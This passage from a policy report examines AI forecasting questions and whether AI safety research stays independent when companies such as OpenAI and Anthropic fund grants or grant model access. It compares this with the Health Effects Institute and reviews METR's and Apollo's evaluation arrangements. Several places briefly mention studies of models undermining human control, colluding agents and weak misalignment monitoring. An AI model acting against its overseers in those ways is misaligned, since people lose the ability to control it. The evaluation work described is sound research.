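That would rarely change a policy. Searching for such questions can still help a body choose research by showing which measurement would do most to settle an argument. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, meant to find out what follows if tests show that AI can do AI research, and where experts disagree most about it. If two camps would draw opposite conclusions from the same test result, a body should find out why before it pays for the test.

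### Questions that miss the event

In the same round of the panel, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. A British official who wanted to know whether the UK might lose access to a leading model would have learned little from a correct answer to the panel's question.

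A sponsor can avoid this by letting judges decide later whether something important enough has happened. But the forecasters then have to predict the judges' decision as well as the event, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the expert panel after readers noticed it had mishandled a question of this kind.

One of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed suggested asking questions from very general to very specific. Cheap AI forecasts make this practical. A body could ask twenty versions of the restriction question, varying the government, date, reason and stage of release. If the answers are all close to 50%, the wording hardly matters. If they range from 10% to 80%, staff will have to work out which of the twenty events would change what they do.

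## Can research stay independent when AI companies supply money and access?

Researchers can take AI companies' money and stay independent if somebody else chooses the topics and who gets funded, and if no company can block publication. Access to models is a harder problem, because a company that lets outsiders study its unreleased systems usually decides who gets in, what they see and which details they may publish.

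### Why public bodies accept the help

Company money lets a public AI safety body fund more research than its own budget allows. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million in UK AISI's Alignment Project, about 21% of the total and enough for twelve average awards. The UK government also lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers, alongside charities and other public bodies. Besides money, grant holders can get computing power, and few university departments could afford much of it themselves.

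Public bodies can replace AI companies' money more easily than access to their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. Even with unlimited government funding, METR would still have needed the companies' permission.

The arrangement puts UK AISI in an awkward position, because it tests the models of companies that help to fund its grants. But it has more reason to worry about losing access to models than about losing the money. The £5.6 million is only about 8% of its funding for a single year, and it could manage without that. It does need early access to models and, unlike the European Commission, has no legal power to demand it.

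### Who chooses the topics and the winners?

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | 2026 multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company backers | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Google.org |
| Size | £27 million | over $10 million | up to $10 million |
| Who sets the topics | UK AISI, guided by outside advisers | the fund's managers, now the companies' own forum | the funders, drawing on their own papers |
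| Who picks the winners | UK AISI, with expert reviewers | judges not named in the announcement | Schmidt Sciences, a charity, runs the process |

When they announced these funds, none of the organisers said whether a company may see results early or delay them. They could clarify this by publishing the relevant clause of the grant agreement.

The Alignment Project gives companies the least control of the three. OpenAI's contribution was announced on the day of the first awards, seven months after UK AISI had published the research topics, so the company can have had little influence on them. Companies could still influence the project through its seven advisers, who, according to UK AISI, "guide the direction and research focus". One works at Google DeepMind. Another, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which the government's announcement did not mention.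 Both are well qualified, and there is no sign that either has favoured a company, but a public body should list such ties next to advisers' names.

The AI Safety Fund has moved closer to its sponsors since it began in 2023. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until the institute closed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the four companies, then took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. The projects cover subjects such as biological risks, hacking and the monitoring of AI agents. Judging by their titles, none examines how well a company keeps its own safety promises.

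FAR.AI and SecureBio both received grants in that round and now design tests of dangerous biological capabilities for the EU's AI Office. SecureBio also works with Anthropic as an evaluator. So few specialists are available that the EU would struggle to find a team with no company connections. It can still ask each contractor what share of its income comes from AI companies, and have someone without such income check a sample of the contractor's work.

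Google DeepMind helped to shape the multi-agent call more directly. It announced the call in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026), together with ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems interact. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* says that three papers inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation. Researchers can ask for up to $1 million to study what happens when huge numbers of AI agents with different owners deal with each other, for example whether they might collude.

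That is a real gap in research, and ARIA would probably have wanted to fill it anyway. But the call is for research on how to deploy all these agents safely, on the assumption that companies will deploy them. A researcher who suspects that companies shouldn't deploy so many would have to look for money elsewhere. A company can influence a field in this way without interfering in any project, by paying for research on the questions it finds useful.

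### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

Medicine has by far the best evidence on whether sponsors affect findings. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, we would therefore expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones to do so:

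50 × 1.27 ≈ 64

Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. There was too little evidence to tell whether they understated side effects.

Some of this difference could be innocent, because manufacturers prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Poor methods don't seem to explain it. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). But a sponsored trial can pass all of these checks and still compare the sponsor's drug with a weak dose of a rival's. A public body therefore has to control the choice of question and comparison as well as check the finished paper.

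There seems to be no similar count for AI safety, and the 1.27 from medicine won't carry over directly. A mathematician with an Alignment Project grant isn't testing OpenAI's product, so OpenAI gains little from any particular answer. The medical evidence is much more relevant to an evaluator who reports on whether a company's new model is safe to release.

Researchers could go easy on a company because they hope to work there, even if no company pays for their research. A young researcher on a 12-month grant knows that the companies they might criticise are also the best-paying employers in the field. Banning evaluators from joining a company for a year or so after evaluating it would reduce this temptation, but would also put good people off evaluating. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest among the rules for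 outside teams working in the company's offices.

### The Health Effects Institute

The best precedent for taking industry money safely comes from research on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and engine makers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980, because neither side trusted the other's science. Each side pays half of the institute's core budget. The manufacturers divide their half according to sales, so a company can't reward or punish the institute over a single study.

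An independent board runs the institute and appoints two committees of scientists. The Research Committee asks the sponsors for advice on priorities, then decides what to study and selects the researchers through open competitions. The Review Committee, whose members have no part in choosing or overseeing the projects, judges the finished work and publishes a commentary with it. The institute publishes results whether or not they suit a sponsor, and takes no position on what the law should be.

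Its hardest test involved the Six Cities study, *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery, Pope and colleagues, 1993), which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, the study found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. When the EPA used this work to justify strict limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers refused because they had promised the participants confidentiality.

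Both sides accepted the Health Effects Institute as a go-between. It chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa, which received the confidential data without making them public. The team first checked the data against the original records and recalculated the main result, getting 28% instead of 26% (Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, 2000, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study of Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*). They then analysed the data in many other ways. The link between pollution and mortality remained, though it was stronger among people with less education.

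The reanalysis is impressive because carmakers helped to pay for it and it strengthened the case for regulating them. But it appeared in July 2000, three years after the EPA issued its limits, which was too late to inform the decision, though it could still help to defend it. The length of task that AI models can handle doubles ten times in three years at the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026.

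A public AI safety body could copy the funding arrangement without the delay. For example, if four companies each paid £2.5 million a year, the government added £10 million, and all of them committed for five years, an independent board could decide on small grants within weeks. The conflict of interests between the funders would be harder to reproduce. The EPA wanted to regulate car exhausts, which set it against the manufacturers, whereas a government that hopes AI companies will invest in its country has less reason to oppose them.

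### Do outsiders study the wrong problems?

AI companies have a good argument for some say in the choice of topics. Only they know how they train their newest models, how their staff use them, and which safeguards have already failed. Outsiders may spend a year on a weakness that a company fixed months ago, or test a training method in a form that nobody uses. For example, researchers on the Alignment Project's study of training on documents about good behaviour had to guess how companies apply the method. ARIA might have dropped its £18 million machine-learning award sooner if someone who had seen the next models had advised it.

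Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the gap is a serious obstacle, writing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that scientists outside the companies struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards because they know so much less.

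But this is a reason to tell outsiders more, not to let companies choose the questions. Insiders can all make the same mistake, which is one reason Resolution's founders wanted independence. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, likewise said that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A public body could follow the Health Effects Institute and invite companies to comment on a draft list of topics. If it published the comments, everyone could see which questions a company had tried to remove.

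### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented example of what an outside team gains from confidential access and what it gives up. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models with some passages removed. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The reviewers worked from the internal version of the report.

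Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough rather than because its safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Still, the right to veto makes every published review less informative, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked others.

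From mid-October, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported. They studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a redaction had affected those conclusions.

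Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research would help competitors. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other scientists most need to see the evidence when it is ambiguous, and here they have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell good evaluators from those that are merely friendly to the companies.

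In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. METR itself has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has. These are fair criticisms, though METR's published record doesn't look like that of a captured organisation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one of Anthropic's conclusions lacked adequate support. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high.

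A public body could reduce the need for trust by having its own staff read the redacted evidence. UK AISI already handles companies' secrets and could ask Anthropic to show two or three AISI staff what METR saw. Those staff couldn't publish it either, but they could tell ministers whether they would have reached METR's conclusion.

### Terms worth settling in advance

METR has been unusually open about the compromises it has made for access. In its pilot with four companies, no company could veto the final report, but each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its decisions.

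A silent exit can mislead readers even if every published word is true. Suppose that 30 of 100 companies have a serious flaw in their monitoring, the evaluator always finds it, and half of the companies with a flaw leave before publication. (These figures are invented.) Readers then see 85 companies, of which 15 have the flaw:

15 ÷ 85 ≈ 18%

They would think the flaw is much rarer than it is. If the evaluator could name the companies that left, each departure would itself be a warning.

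OpenAI's first agreements with outside teams show why it is useful for researchers to be able to discuss the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine human control.

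Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps so far that Apollo couldn't determine whether the models might act against users. Without the right to explain such limits, Apollo might have had to publish a vague result in the spring, which readers could easily have mistaken for good news.

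A public body that pays for such work should make this right a condition of the money. It could also give the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request redactions, and require the researchers to say how each one affects their conclusions. If a company refuses these terms, the body should announce the refusal before the model's release, while ministers and customers can still take it into account.
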